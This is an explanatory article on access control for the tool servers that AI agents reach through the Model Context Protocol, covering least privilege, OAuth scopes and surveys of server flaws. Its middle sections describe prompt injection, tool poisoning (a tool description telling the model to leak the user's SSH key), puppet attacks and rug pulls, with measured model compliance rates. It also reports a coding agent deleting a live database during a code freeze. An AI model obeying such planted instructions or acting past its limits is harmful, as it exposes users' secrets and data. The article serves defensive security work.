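# Access control for the tool servers that AI agents use

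## Agents, tool servers and the basics of access control

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Many of these actions pass through tool servers, which are programs that read files, query databases or call web services at the model's request. Access control for tool servers determines which of these operations are allowed. Its main ideas come from the operating systems of the 1960s and 1970s, and most of them still apply. The new difficulty is that an agent takes its instructions in ordinary language, including some of the text in documents it reads.

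Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits in their July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure above 400 million. Automated builds also download these kits, so neither figure measures the number of users. PulseMCP, a public directory, listed about 6,000 servers in September 2025. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that such servers typically run directly on the user's machine with few or no restrictions.

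### One turn of an agent

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. For each server, the host creates one client, the part of the application that connects only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principles that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should receive only the information it needs. The latter principle applies to data sent over the protocol and does not limit what a server running on the user's laptop can read from the disk.

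Bühler and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to document some source code. The agent has a FileSystem server, with the tools `read-file` and `write-file`, and a Fetch server, whose tool `web-fetch` retrieves web pages about the libraries the code uses.

The user names the source directory and asks for the documentation. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with the name of each tool, a description in plain English and a schema of its parameters. The host puts this material into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model then proposes a call. It cannot open a file itself; it can only produce text that names a tool and its arguments, and the client turns that text into a message to the server:

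```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read-file",
    "arguments": { "path": "src/parser.py" }
  }
}
```

The format follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), but the file name is invented and the example omits the protocol version and client metadata that every real request carries. The server reads the file and returns its text and an error flag. The host adds the text to the context, and the model proposes the next step, perhaps a `web-fetch` of a library's manual. Later it might propose a `write-file` for the README. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the host stops it after a timeout or too many calls.

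Tool descriptions and results reach the model as text, through the same channel as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the data as if it were a command. But each tool call is a separate message that ordinary code can inspect and refuse before the call runs. The July 2026 version of the protocol made this easier. Earlier versions opened a connection with a handshake and could tie later messages to a session. Now each request carries the information needed to interpret it, and over HTTP its headers include the method and tool names.

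MCP itself enforces very little. The maintainers write in *Tools* that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in a specification is only a recommendation. Bühler and colleagues point out that the protocol defines messages and roles but leaves the host and its engineers to enforce any policy.

### Why a local server holds the user's rights

The Model Context Protocol (2026) has two standard transports. A remote server receives each message as an HTTP request. The client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams.

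A server launched this way gets the user's rights. Operating systems attach rights to user accounts, and a new process normally runs under the account of the process that started it. The user starts the host and the host starts the server, so the server can open nearly every file that the user can, including private keys. Nobody has to decide to grant these rights. Some systems add separate controls; macOS, for example, requires the user's permission before a program can use the camera. In the example, the FileSystem server needs only one directory and the Fetch server needs no documents, but both can reach the whole home directory.

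The protocol's maintainers treat this as a known property of the design. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the project's transport for local servers is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants a server to run with fewer rights must isolate it themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the project's guidance for developers, again uses "SHOULD" when it recommends that clients launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let users grant more where a server needs it.

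A remote server runs on someone else's machine and does not have a local server's access to the user's files. What it can do for the user depends on the access token the client presents and any credentials the server's operator gave it.

### Policies and the component that enforces them

Security engineers describe an access by its subject (the party that acts), its object (the resource) and its action. In "the FileSystem server reads `src/parser.py`", the server is the subject, the file is the object and reading is the action. A policy is a set of rules that defines *P*, the set of allowed triples. Under deny by default, a request (*s*, *o*, *a*) passes only if it belongs to *P*, so an access that nobody thought of is blocked. A list of forbidden accesses would let it through. Under deny by default, a new server function may stay blocked until someone updates the policy, a drawback that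 Bühler and colleagues acknowledge for their system.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the rights its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in a 1975 survey of how computer systems protect information. Let *N* be the set of accesses that an agent's task needs, and *P* the set it is permitted. If *P* leaves out part of *N*, the task fails. Any access in *P* but not in *N* is excess and will be used only by mistake or by an attacker. For the documentation agent, *N* consists only of reading the source directory, writing the README, and connecting to the sites that document the libraries. Without restrictions, *P* includes almost everything the user can do.

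Even a careful policy writer still faces two difficulties. First, *N* depends on the task, and part of it becomes clear only as the agent works, since the agent learns which manuals it needs by reading the code. Second, a harmful action may lie inside *N*. For example, an agent that writes a dangerous installation command into the README uses a permission the job requires. This is in-policy misuse, and Bühler and colleagues say explicitly that access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the policy.

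A policy also needs a component to enforce it. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the ideal one, now known as a reference monitor. It must be invoked on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify by analysis and testing.

An instruction to the model such as "never read private keys" meets none of these conditions. A local server can open a key without going through the model, injected text can change how the model behaves, and nobody can verify a network of billions of parameters in the way Anderson meant. The argument for enforcing policy in ordinary code is that it comes closer to meeting the conditions, though real enforcement points still fall short. For example, the sandbox that Bühler and colleagues built relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, which together are far too large for anyone to verify in full.

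### Names, capabilities and the confused deputy

Systems can record a policy in two quite different ways. With an access list, each object carries a list of the subjects that may use it. A program asks for the object by name, and the system looks up whether that program is on the list; ordinary file permissions work like this. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both picks out an object and conveys the right to use it. On Unix, one process can open a file and pass the open file to another process, which can then read that file even if it could never have opened it by name. (The word has looser uses in this field. MCP's documents call any feature that a client or server supports a "capability", and in permission manifests a declared capability is a kind of resource that a server needs.)

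The difference matters when a program acts for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it the right to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

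The access checks in Hardy's case worked as designed. The compiler had the right to write to the billing file and the user did not, but the request contained only a file name and did not specify whose authority should apply. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler a file already open for writing, which was impossible for the billing file because the user had no right to open it that way.

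An agent is constantly in the compiler's position. Suppose a page that the documentation agent fetches contains an instruction to read the user's private key. The model passes the key's path to `read-file`, and the operating system allows the read because the server runs under the user's account. The web page's author, who has no rights on the machine, chose the file, and the user's account provided the authority to read it. If the FileSystem server held only a reference to the source directory, it could not open the key. Capabilities would not stop the agent from following an instruction to delete half the README, however, because it legitimately has write access to that file. The maintainers' *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in proxy servers that lets an attacker reuse consent the user gave earlier.

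The same distinction appears in MCP's guidance on tools that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server returns an identifier, which the model repeats in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, the guidance is that the identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every call. If it doesn't, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket, so the identifier should be hard to guess and should expire. Even then the protection is rather weak, because the identifier is in the model's context and injected text could cause the model to disclose it.

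### Where a check can sit

A component can see and block an access at four places between the user's request and the file or record that the request reaches.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program (the host) | The user's request, the whole conversation, every proposed call and every result | What a server does once it has the call |
| Gateway between clients and servers | Tool lists, tool names, arguments and results on every connection that runs through it | The conversation, the inside of a server, and any tool or local server that the host runs without the gateway |
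| Operating system under the server | Each file, network connection and process that the server opens | Which tool call or task led to the access, and what the data mean |
| Remote server | The caller's token, the arguments, and its own records, such as who owns a document | The conversation, the other servers, and whether the user or injected text prompted the call |

Suppose a filesystem server returns `src/parser.py` as asked but also uploads the user's private key to a stranger. The call and its result look normal at the host and the gateway. Only the operating system can detect the server opening the key and the connection. Now suppose a mail server works correctly, but injected text causes an agent to send a report to the wrong person. The operating system detects only the usual connection to the mail service. A gateway can read the recipient's address and block the call if a rule already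 excludes that address, but it has no access to the conversation in which the user named someone else. The host has both the address and the conversation, but it can use them to catch the error only if its developers wrote code that compares them.

The July 2026 headers are especially useful to gateways, which can now allow or refuse a call by tool name without opening the body of the message. A server's developer can also mark parameters, such as the region for a database query, for the client to copy into headers. A server's descriptions of its own tools are a less reliable basis for access rules. MCP requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a check exempted every tool marked as harmless, a server could avoid the check by marking its own tools that way.

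Remote servers can both refuse calls and hide tools. Under the current specification, a server can vary its response to `tools/list` according to the caller's authorization, for example by omitting a deletion tool when the caller has read-only rights. Hiding a tool does not replace checking the call, and the maintainers require servers to implement proper access controls even if they hide tools.

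### How tests score a defence

Much of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks across four simulated settings, each of which also has a set of attacker's goals: an office workspace with mail, calendar and files (40 tasks, 6 goals); a Slack-style chat (21 tasks, 5 goals); travel booking (20 tasks, 7 goals); and banking (16 tasks, 9 goals). The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in its setting, which yields 629 injection cases.

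*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes one of them. The user asks who else is invited to a networking event and requests their addresses and a summary. The agent looks up the event, whose description contains a planted instruction to email an address the attacker controls. In the logged run, the agent had no defence and followed the instruction.

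AgentDojo's code inspects the state of the simulated setting after a run to decide whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Two measures follow:

- Attack success rate is the number of injection cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, divided by all injection cases.
- Benign utility is the share of the ordinary tasks that the agent completes, with no attack present, while the defence is on.

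In the logs that Shavit analysed, attacks on an undefended agent built on a GPT-4o model from May 2024 succeeded in 300 of the 629 cases, a rate of 47.7%. Attack success and benign utility should be read together, because a defence that blocks every tool call reduces attack success to zero but also reduces benign utility to nearly zero. Each task accounts for about one percentage point of benign utility, so a gap of two points between defences may reflect a difference of only two tasks.

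Papers do not always define attack success the same way. Shavit replays old logs through a defence and counts an attack as stopped if the defence would have flagged the first malicious call. Because the replay has no live agent, this assumes that the agent would not have found another route. AgentDojo's attacker controls the data that tools return but not the tools' code, so the benchmark is a much better test of gateways, task-based permissions and data labels than of sandboxes. Bühler and colleagues tested their sandbox on a small set of malicious and vulnerable servers and counted the attacks it blocked.

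## What an unrestricted tool server exposes

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, which parts of it the defenders trust and what an attacker could gain. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who controls a server that the user has connected to an agent. They also assume that the agent works as its developers intended but that text from the server can mislead it, so they treat everything the server sends as untrusted. Bühler and colleagues started from this model when designing their sandbox. Other researchers add attackers who control no server.

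### Attackers and what they can reach

Someone who writes a malicious server can put harmful code in the program, harmful instructions in the tool descriptions, or both. An attacker who did not write the server can do the same by taking over its package, its code repository or its listing in a registry (a public index where users look for servers). Li and Gao (2025) study such takeovers in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They assume that registries and hosts are honest but check too little, and that nobody has tampered with the model.

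An attacker who writes a web page or email that the agent reads controls only that text. The attacker cannot run code on the user's machine but may get the agent to misuse non-malicious servers. Strangers can also attack a server on the public internet directly, without using an agent. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) assumes an attacker who can send HTTP requests to the server but has no login and has never seen the source code.

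What an attacker can gain depends on where the server runs. A local server can access the user's files and any credentials the host passes to it in environment variables. A remote server may hold a database password or a token for the user's mail, and it may be able to reach internal addresses that outsiders can't. One of Padilla's examples is the metadata service in Amazon's cloud, which can give temporary credentials to the machines running there. If a server fetches any address its caller names, a stranger can make it fetch the metadata service's address, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

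### Five attacks through a tool server

Song and colleagues describe four kinds of attack: tool poisoning, puppet attacks, rug pulls, and the use of malicious resources outside the protocol. Bühler and colleagues keep the first three and add prompt injection and application-level attacks, which gives the following five.

| Attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Malicious text leads the agent to misuse a server | A web page tells the agent to read private files through a filesystem server |
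| Tool poisoning | The attacker plants instructions in a tool's description | The description of `get_company_data` tells the agent to read a confidential file |
| Puppet attack | One server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool | A poisoned description changes the address that an honest `web-fetch` tool visits |
| Rug pull | The server is harmless until the user trusts it, and then changes | After the third call, the description of `get_weather_forecast` tells the agent to collect API keys from a configuration file |
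| Application-level attack | The attacker exploits or alters the server's own code, without going through the model | A maps server sends its requests to the attacker's machine |

System resources here are files, network connections and the operating system's other interfaces. Bühler and colleagues define an application-level attack as one that involves these resources. The other four kinds of attack work through the model and may never touch them. For instance, an injected instruction could make a tool always return the same answer, which misleads the user but opens no file. The researchers leave such cases out of their threat model because a sandbox would have nothing to block.

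The maps server shows why reading a server's code may not be enough. In an example that Bühler and colleagues reproduce, a function first sets the address to Google's maps service, then replaces it with a different address assembled from lists of character codes (51, 53, 46, 51, 52 spell "35.34"). Anyone who searches the source for a suspicious address will find only Google's. The tool's description is also truthful. A rule that let this server connect only to Google's address would stop the attack even if nobody noticed the hidden address.

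In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Li and Gao built a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers and also takes a text parameter called `sidenote`. The description contains instructions for the model to read the user's private SSH key, used for logging in to other machines, and pass it in as `sidenote`. When the user asks for a sum, the model first calls the host's own file-reading tool on the key. The host returns the contents, the model puts them in the arguments of `add`, and the host sends them to the attacker's server. Confining that server would not have prevented the theft, because it never opens the file and receives the key as an ordinary argument.

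A puppet attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. In another test by Li and Gao, the description of `add` gives the attacker's address as the real recipient of any email. The model reads all the tool descriptions before choosing a tool, so when the user asks it to send an email, it passes the attacker's address to the legitimate `send_email` tool. Three of the four hosts they tested hid tool arguments by default, so the user would see only that the email had gone out.

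These attacks often worked. Li and Gao tested tool poisoning on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, four host applications for working with a model on one's own computer, and ran each combination of host and model five times. When the poisoned description contained an instruction to use one of the host's built-in tools, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, and GPT-4o complied in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the host. Gemini sometimes identified the instruction as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed it anyway. A variant that put the instructions in a fake error message ("a required parameter is missing") usually worked at least as well. With only five runs per combination, one different outcome changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and Li and Gao claim only that the attacks are feasible.

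Song and colleagues made 30 attempts per attack type against five models and reported an average success rate of about 66%. They did not test rug pulls separately because they reasoned that, after the change, a rug pull works like tool poisoning or a puppet attack. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models. However, the hosts also pass on whatever the model proposes, a separate weakness that a better model does not fix.

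### How a hostile server reaches the user

A user typically adds a server by putting a few lines in the host's configuration file. For a local server, these lines name a command and its arguments, which the host runs. The command is often `npx`, which downloads a package from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, and starts it. Li and Gao point out that with the `latest` tag, `npx` fetches the newest version each time it runs. The package's author can therefore carry out a rug pull without the user doing anything.

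Anyone who can change the configuration file can choose a program for the host to run. In April 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic were in dispute over commands started this way. One argument for treating such commands as a flaw in the protocol's software is that people think of the file as just settings. If an application fills it in from a web form or a downloaded project, an outsider may be able to run commands, and a check in the shared software kits could protect many applications at once. The opposing argument, which matches the maintainers' security policy, is that the local transport is meant to start programs.

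A list of permitted commands would offer limited protection, because it would have to include `npx`, a normal way to start a server, which will run any package passed to it as an argument. Better protection comes from controlling who can write the configuration and from limiting what the program can do once it starts.

An attacker may also be able to replace a server that a registry lists. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries only link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. GitHub lets other people register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 pointed to account names that anyone could have claimed and used to put a new server at the old address. Another 304 listings were open to a similar takeover because the owner had renamed the account. Li and Gao did not carry out any takeovers,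 so these figures show only how many were possible.

A set of 5,659 configuration examples that developers had published on one registry contained nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. A token like this can give an attacker write access to the developer's public repositories, which would let the attacker plant instructions in a server that people already trust.

To test whether registries would reject a suspicious submission, Song and colleagues uploaded a test server to three platforms, and all three accepted it. However, for ethical reasons the server contained no harmful function and its documentation disclosed this, so a reviewer looking for malicious code would have found none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the platforms accept submissions openly than that they fail to detect malicious ones. In a separate study, 20 participants used a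 simulated platform with eight harmless servers and four malicious ones, and had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

Even if a user chooses a server carefully, the server can change later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. About 41% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were edits to descriptions, and 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect changes to the text that the model reads.

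The host may run a different tool from the one that was approved. Li and Gao connected two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor always ran the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other one. An approval or policy rule attached to a tool name gives little protection if the host can run a different tool with the same name.

### What surveys of real servers measure

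Published estimates of how many servers are dangerous range from a few percent to nearly all. Much of the gap comes from differences in the studies' definitions of "dangerous" and their methods of checking for it.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search the source code of 2,562 servers from one online marketplace for calls that use four kinds of resource. The program found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls such as starting another process in 1,237 (48%), file access in 613 (24%) and direct use of memory in 25 (1%).

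The counts in this study don't establish that servers have more rights than they need, although Bühler and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence for "widespread over-privileged servers". A search tool, for example, can't work without the network, so its network calls are no sign of excess rights. The counts are more useful as a rough guide to which permissions servers would request if they had to. About half would request permission to use system functions such as starting processes, and that permission is hard to confine.

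In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,899 open-source servers for flaws, using a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. They report general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In the four link-only registries, which listed 52,539 servers in total, Li and Gao's analyser flagged exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers and suspicious or vulnerable descriptions in only 18.

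Scanner results like these need checking. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and prepared more than 37,000 of them for live testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also disagreed about the same servers.

Kraishan tried to correct for such errors. The official registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and source code was available for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for patterns associated with eight weaknesses, and Kraishan checked 42 alerts by hand for each weakness that produced any. The corrected rate is the share of servers flagged multiplied by the share of checked alerts that were real. For command injection, where an attacker's input ends up running as a command, the rate is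 (152 / 14,353) × (7 / 42), or about 0.18%.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Real alerts out of 42 checked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing web requests | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Caller's token forwarded to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
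| Over-broad authority | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | no alerts | none |

About 7.6% of the servers had a high-severity weakness after correction. A server's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with its number of findings. Only one person labelled the alerts, and the scan could not cover the third of the registry that had no code available.

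The low rate for over-broad authority reflects only what Kraishan's patterns could find in the code, such as a request for every available scope. It does not measure the rights that the operating system gives a running server, even one with clean code.

Kraishan's finding of no tool poisoning is also weaker than it looks. Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% on its prevalence from all 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. Applying the same formula to those raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scanner's patterns would also miss disguised instructions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that crude poisoning of the kind seen in demonstrations is common in the official registry, and it fits poorly with the 5.5% that Hasan and colleagues report.

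Source code does not show how someone has deployed a server. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes MCP servers as generally intended for local use or a trusted network. According to Padilla, an independent researcher, Censys data included more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers by May 2026. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers and actively tested 414. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including database injection and the request forgery described earlier. In one case, the evidence was that a request aimed at the cloud metadata service took 11.9 seconds instead of the normal 0.3.

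Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the standard way to grant an application limited access to an account. This figure doesn't measure how many servers are open to everyone, because a server can authenticate its callers in other ways, such as with an API key, and some servers offer only public data. The figure is consistent with Kraishan's 6.83%, because Padilla tested only servers already on the internet, while Kraishan looked for specific signs of exposure in the code and included many servers that run locally.

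Far fewer flaws have been confirmed. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) starts from 119 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and validates 24 as MCP vulnerabilities in a February 2026 snapshot. Most of the 24 are critical or high in severity, and they affect clients and software development kits as well as servers. The main types include command injection and access to files outside the permitted directory. The catalogue contains only flaws that people have found and reported, so 24 is not an estimate of the total.

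### Three flaws in official servers

Servers from established organisations have some of the same problems. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-supported tool and published details of flaws in three, all of which connect agents to databases.

The server for Apache Doris, a database for data analysis, verified the caller's token, assigned a clearance level from public to secret, and validated each query. But the function that ran queries also took a database name and placed it, unchecked, in front of the query. An attacker could put complete database commands in the name, and the validator didn't stop them because it examined only the first part of the combined text. Because of this one parameter, the server didn't meet James Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

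The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, had no authentication when it ran over HTTP, and it accepted connections on all the machine's network interfaces. It required each query to begin with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading data, but anyone who could reach the server could still read any table. Akamai warns that the flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10.0, could lead to a full takeover of the database.

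Anyone who could reach the server for Alibaba's RDS database service could, without logging in, call a tool that could reveal the names and layout of tables. This flaw exposes less than the others, but the information would help an attacker plan a later query.

StarTree, the company behind the Pinot server, added optional authentication two weeks after Akamai contacted it, but the weak query check remained in the code. Apache patched the Doris server in about a month. Alibaba decided after eight days not to fix its server. Akamai considers the three servers representative of a wider problem, but it did not publish a rate for other servers. The cases illustrate that the database account a server uses matters as much as the server's own checks. A read-only account restricted to a few tables would have limited the damage from both query flaws, and Akamai recommends least privilege for these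 connections.

### Incidents and the NSA's assessment

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an assessment that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026, describes several cases involving real products. In one, users of the GitHub MCP server had given its tools access to everything their accounts could reach. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish the contents in a public one. Both actions were within the rights the users had granted. A token limited to one repository would have prevented the tool from reading the private code.

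In another case, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp, the messaging service. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that steered the client into disclosing the user's messages. The attack combined a rug pull with a puppet attack. A check of the malicious server's code or file access would have missed it, because the trusted server supplied the messages.

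The agency's third example is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test servers. The program accepted unverified input, so an attacker could use crafted messages to run code on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The NSA does not name any victims in these three cases, and the WhatsApp attack was a demonstration.

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, a programming platform, where a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had access to the database and misinterpreted empty inputs. There was an instruction not to make changes, but nothing between the agent and the database enforced it.

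The NSA concludes that the security of an MCP system depends mostly on how carefully people implement it. It objects that authorization is optional, that the protocol provides no way to exchange role-based permissions, and that a trusted server can often gain new abilities without new approval. It cites the November 2025 version of the specification, so some of its criticism of the protocol may not apply to the July 2026 version.

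Many of the NSA's recommendations are ordinary security practice. It advises organisations to run tools in sandboxes, deny servers access to files and networks they do not need, and send outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specific addresses. It also advises them to validate parameters, log every tool call and treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step. The agency suggests scanning internal networks for unapproved MCP servers. Scanners can help here, but given Chen and colleagues' results, someone should confirm an alert before acting on it.

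## Authorization at remote servers

A remote server can act on accounts that the user holds elsewhere, such as a file store or a calendar. If the user gave the agent a password, the agent would have every right the user has. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, which carries named rights, called scopes, and normally expires. MCP takes its authorization rules for remote servers from parts of the OAuth 2.1 draft and several related standards.

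Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the central page of these rules in the July 2026 specification, distinguishes three parties. The tool server holds the resource. The client requests access on the user's behalf. The authorization server logs the user in, asks for consent and issues the token. One company may run both servers, or the tool server may rely on an outside login service.

### How the client gets a token

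Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder in an online file store, and the host has never connected to the store's tool server.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server replies with HTTP status 401, which means that the request needs authorization. A header in the reply should name the scopes the request needs, here `files:read`, and usually gives the address of a metadata document. If the address is missing, the client looks in a standard place.
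2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the tool server accepts. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, including the addresses for login and for tokens.
3. The client obtains a client ID that the authorization server will recognise, unless it already has one.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request names the scopes and the tool server, and it includes a hash of a secret that the client has just generated. The user logs in and approves or refuses.
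5. After an approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client exchanges the code for a token and must send the secret with it. The authorization server issues the token only if the secret matches the earlier hash.
6. The client repeats its first request with the token in a header, and adds the token to every later request. The tool server checks that the token is valid, that it names this server as its audience and that its scopes cover the operation.

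In PKCE, the client first sends a hash of a secret and later sends the secret itself, so a stolen authorization code is useless to anyone who lacks the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for PKCE. The client's software writes tokens into HTTP headers, so the model never needs to see them.

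The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, stresses that discovery keeps the agent from having to guess where to log in or being tricked into using the wrong place. This holds only if the tool server is honest, because a malicious one can name its own authorization server.

Registration was awkward for MCP because agents often connect to servers whose operators have never heard of the client. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to register. If the two sides already have a relationship, the client uses an ID that someone set up in advance. Otherwise, the preferred method is a Client ID Metadata Document, a short file that the client's developer publishes at an HTTPS address, which serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside matches the address, and reads the client's name and the addresses to which the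 server may send authorization codes. The server can accept clients from any domain or only from some. In the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, the client posts its details and receives a new ID. The maintainers deprecated this method in July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a revision without it.

A metadata document shows who controls a domain, which is weak proof of identity for desktop programs. Desktop programs usually receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address on the user's own machine, and the document can't show which program is listening there. A malicious program could present a well-known client's document, open a local port and wait for the code, while the user sees the well-known client's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must therefore display the hostname that will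 receive the code, and should add a warning when it is only `localhost`.

### A deletion with a read-only token

The user has granted `files:read`, and the agent lists the folder and opens a few files. The model then proposes to delete an old draft. MCP does not define scope names, so each server's operator chooses them. Suppose this operator counts deletion as a kind of writing, which needs `files:write`. The server refuses the call with a reply like this, shortened here by the address of the metadata document:

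```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

The draft is still there. A client that acts for a user should now attempt what the specification calls step-up authorization. Let *R* be the set of scopes the client has requested so far and *C* the set in the server's reply. The client asks for the union:

*R* ∪ *C* = {`files:read`} ∪ {`files:write`} = {`files:read`, `files:write`}

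It opens the browser again with a request that contains, among other fields, the following (placeholders in capitals):

```text
response_type=code
scope=files:read files:write
resource=ADDRESS-OF-THE-TOOL-SERVER
code_challenge=HASH-OF-A-NEW-SECRET
code_challenge_method=S256
```

The client asks for the union because the 403 reply is only required to list the scopes for the current operation. If the client requested `files:write` alone, it might get a token that can delete files but no longer read them. If the user approves the request, the client retries the deletion with the new token. If the user refuses, the deletion fails, and the client should not keep asking. The union includes every scope the client has requested, even those the user refused, so a refused scope could reappear in the next request. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to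 remember recent failures.

This check is stronger than an instruction to the model, because even a thoroughly deceived agent cannot delete the draft until someone approves a wider token. But the new token allows every operation that the server classifies under `files:write`, on every file the scope reaches, until it expires. An instruction planted in the next file could make the agent delete something else without another approval. The needed set *N* shrinks again once the draft is deleted, but the permitted set *P* stays larger because the step-up procedure only adds scopes. An agent that runs on its own credentials, with no user present, may attempt a step-up or give up. If it tries, the authorization server alone decides whether to grant the wider token.

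How much access a user grants at the start depends largely on the server's developer. If the first 401 reply doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope that the server's metadata lists as supported. The maintainers defend this by arguing that a general-purpose client knows too little about each service to choose, and that the user and the authorization server can still narrow the request. They intend the list to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use. If a developer lists every scope the server has, which the maintainers call a common mistake, the user sees a request for all of them on the first consent page.

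A 403 reply involves a similar trade-off. The server can ask for only the scopes that the blocked operation needs, or add related ones that the client will probably need soon. The maintainers recommend adding the related scopes because the user then sees fewer prompts. But this also grants rights before anyone has shown a need for them, which conflicts somewhat with the least privilege the maintainers recommend elsewhere.

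### Why a token must stay with its server

Many tool servers are thin layers over another company's web service. The developer of the file server could save work by having it accept the user's storage service token from the client and forward it unchanged. The maintainers call this token passthrough and forbid it. A tool server that needs another service must act as an OAuth client of that service and obtain a separate token.

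A token that several services accept is only as safe as the least careful of them. For example, a user might connect an agent to both a file server and a malicious weather server. If the file server accepted tokens meant for the weather server, the weather server's operator could copy one from an incoming request and use it to read the user's files. MCP prevents this with resource indicators. The client puts the tool server's address in the `resource` field of both its authorization request and its token request, and the authorization server marks the token with that address as its audience. The file server must reject a token meant for any other server.

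Forwarding tokens also undermines controls at both the tool server and the storage service. If a client can use the same token directly with the storage service, it can bypass the tool server's rate limits and input checks. The storage service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to trace. A thief with a stolen token can also extract data through a tool server that forwards tokens without checking them.

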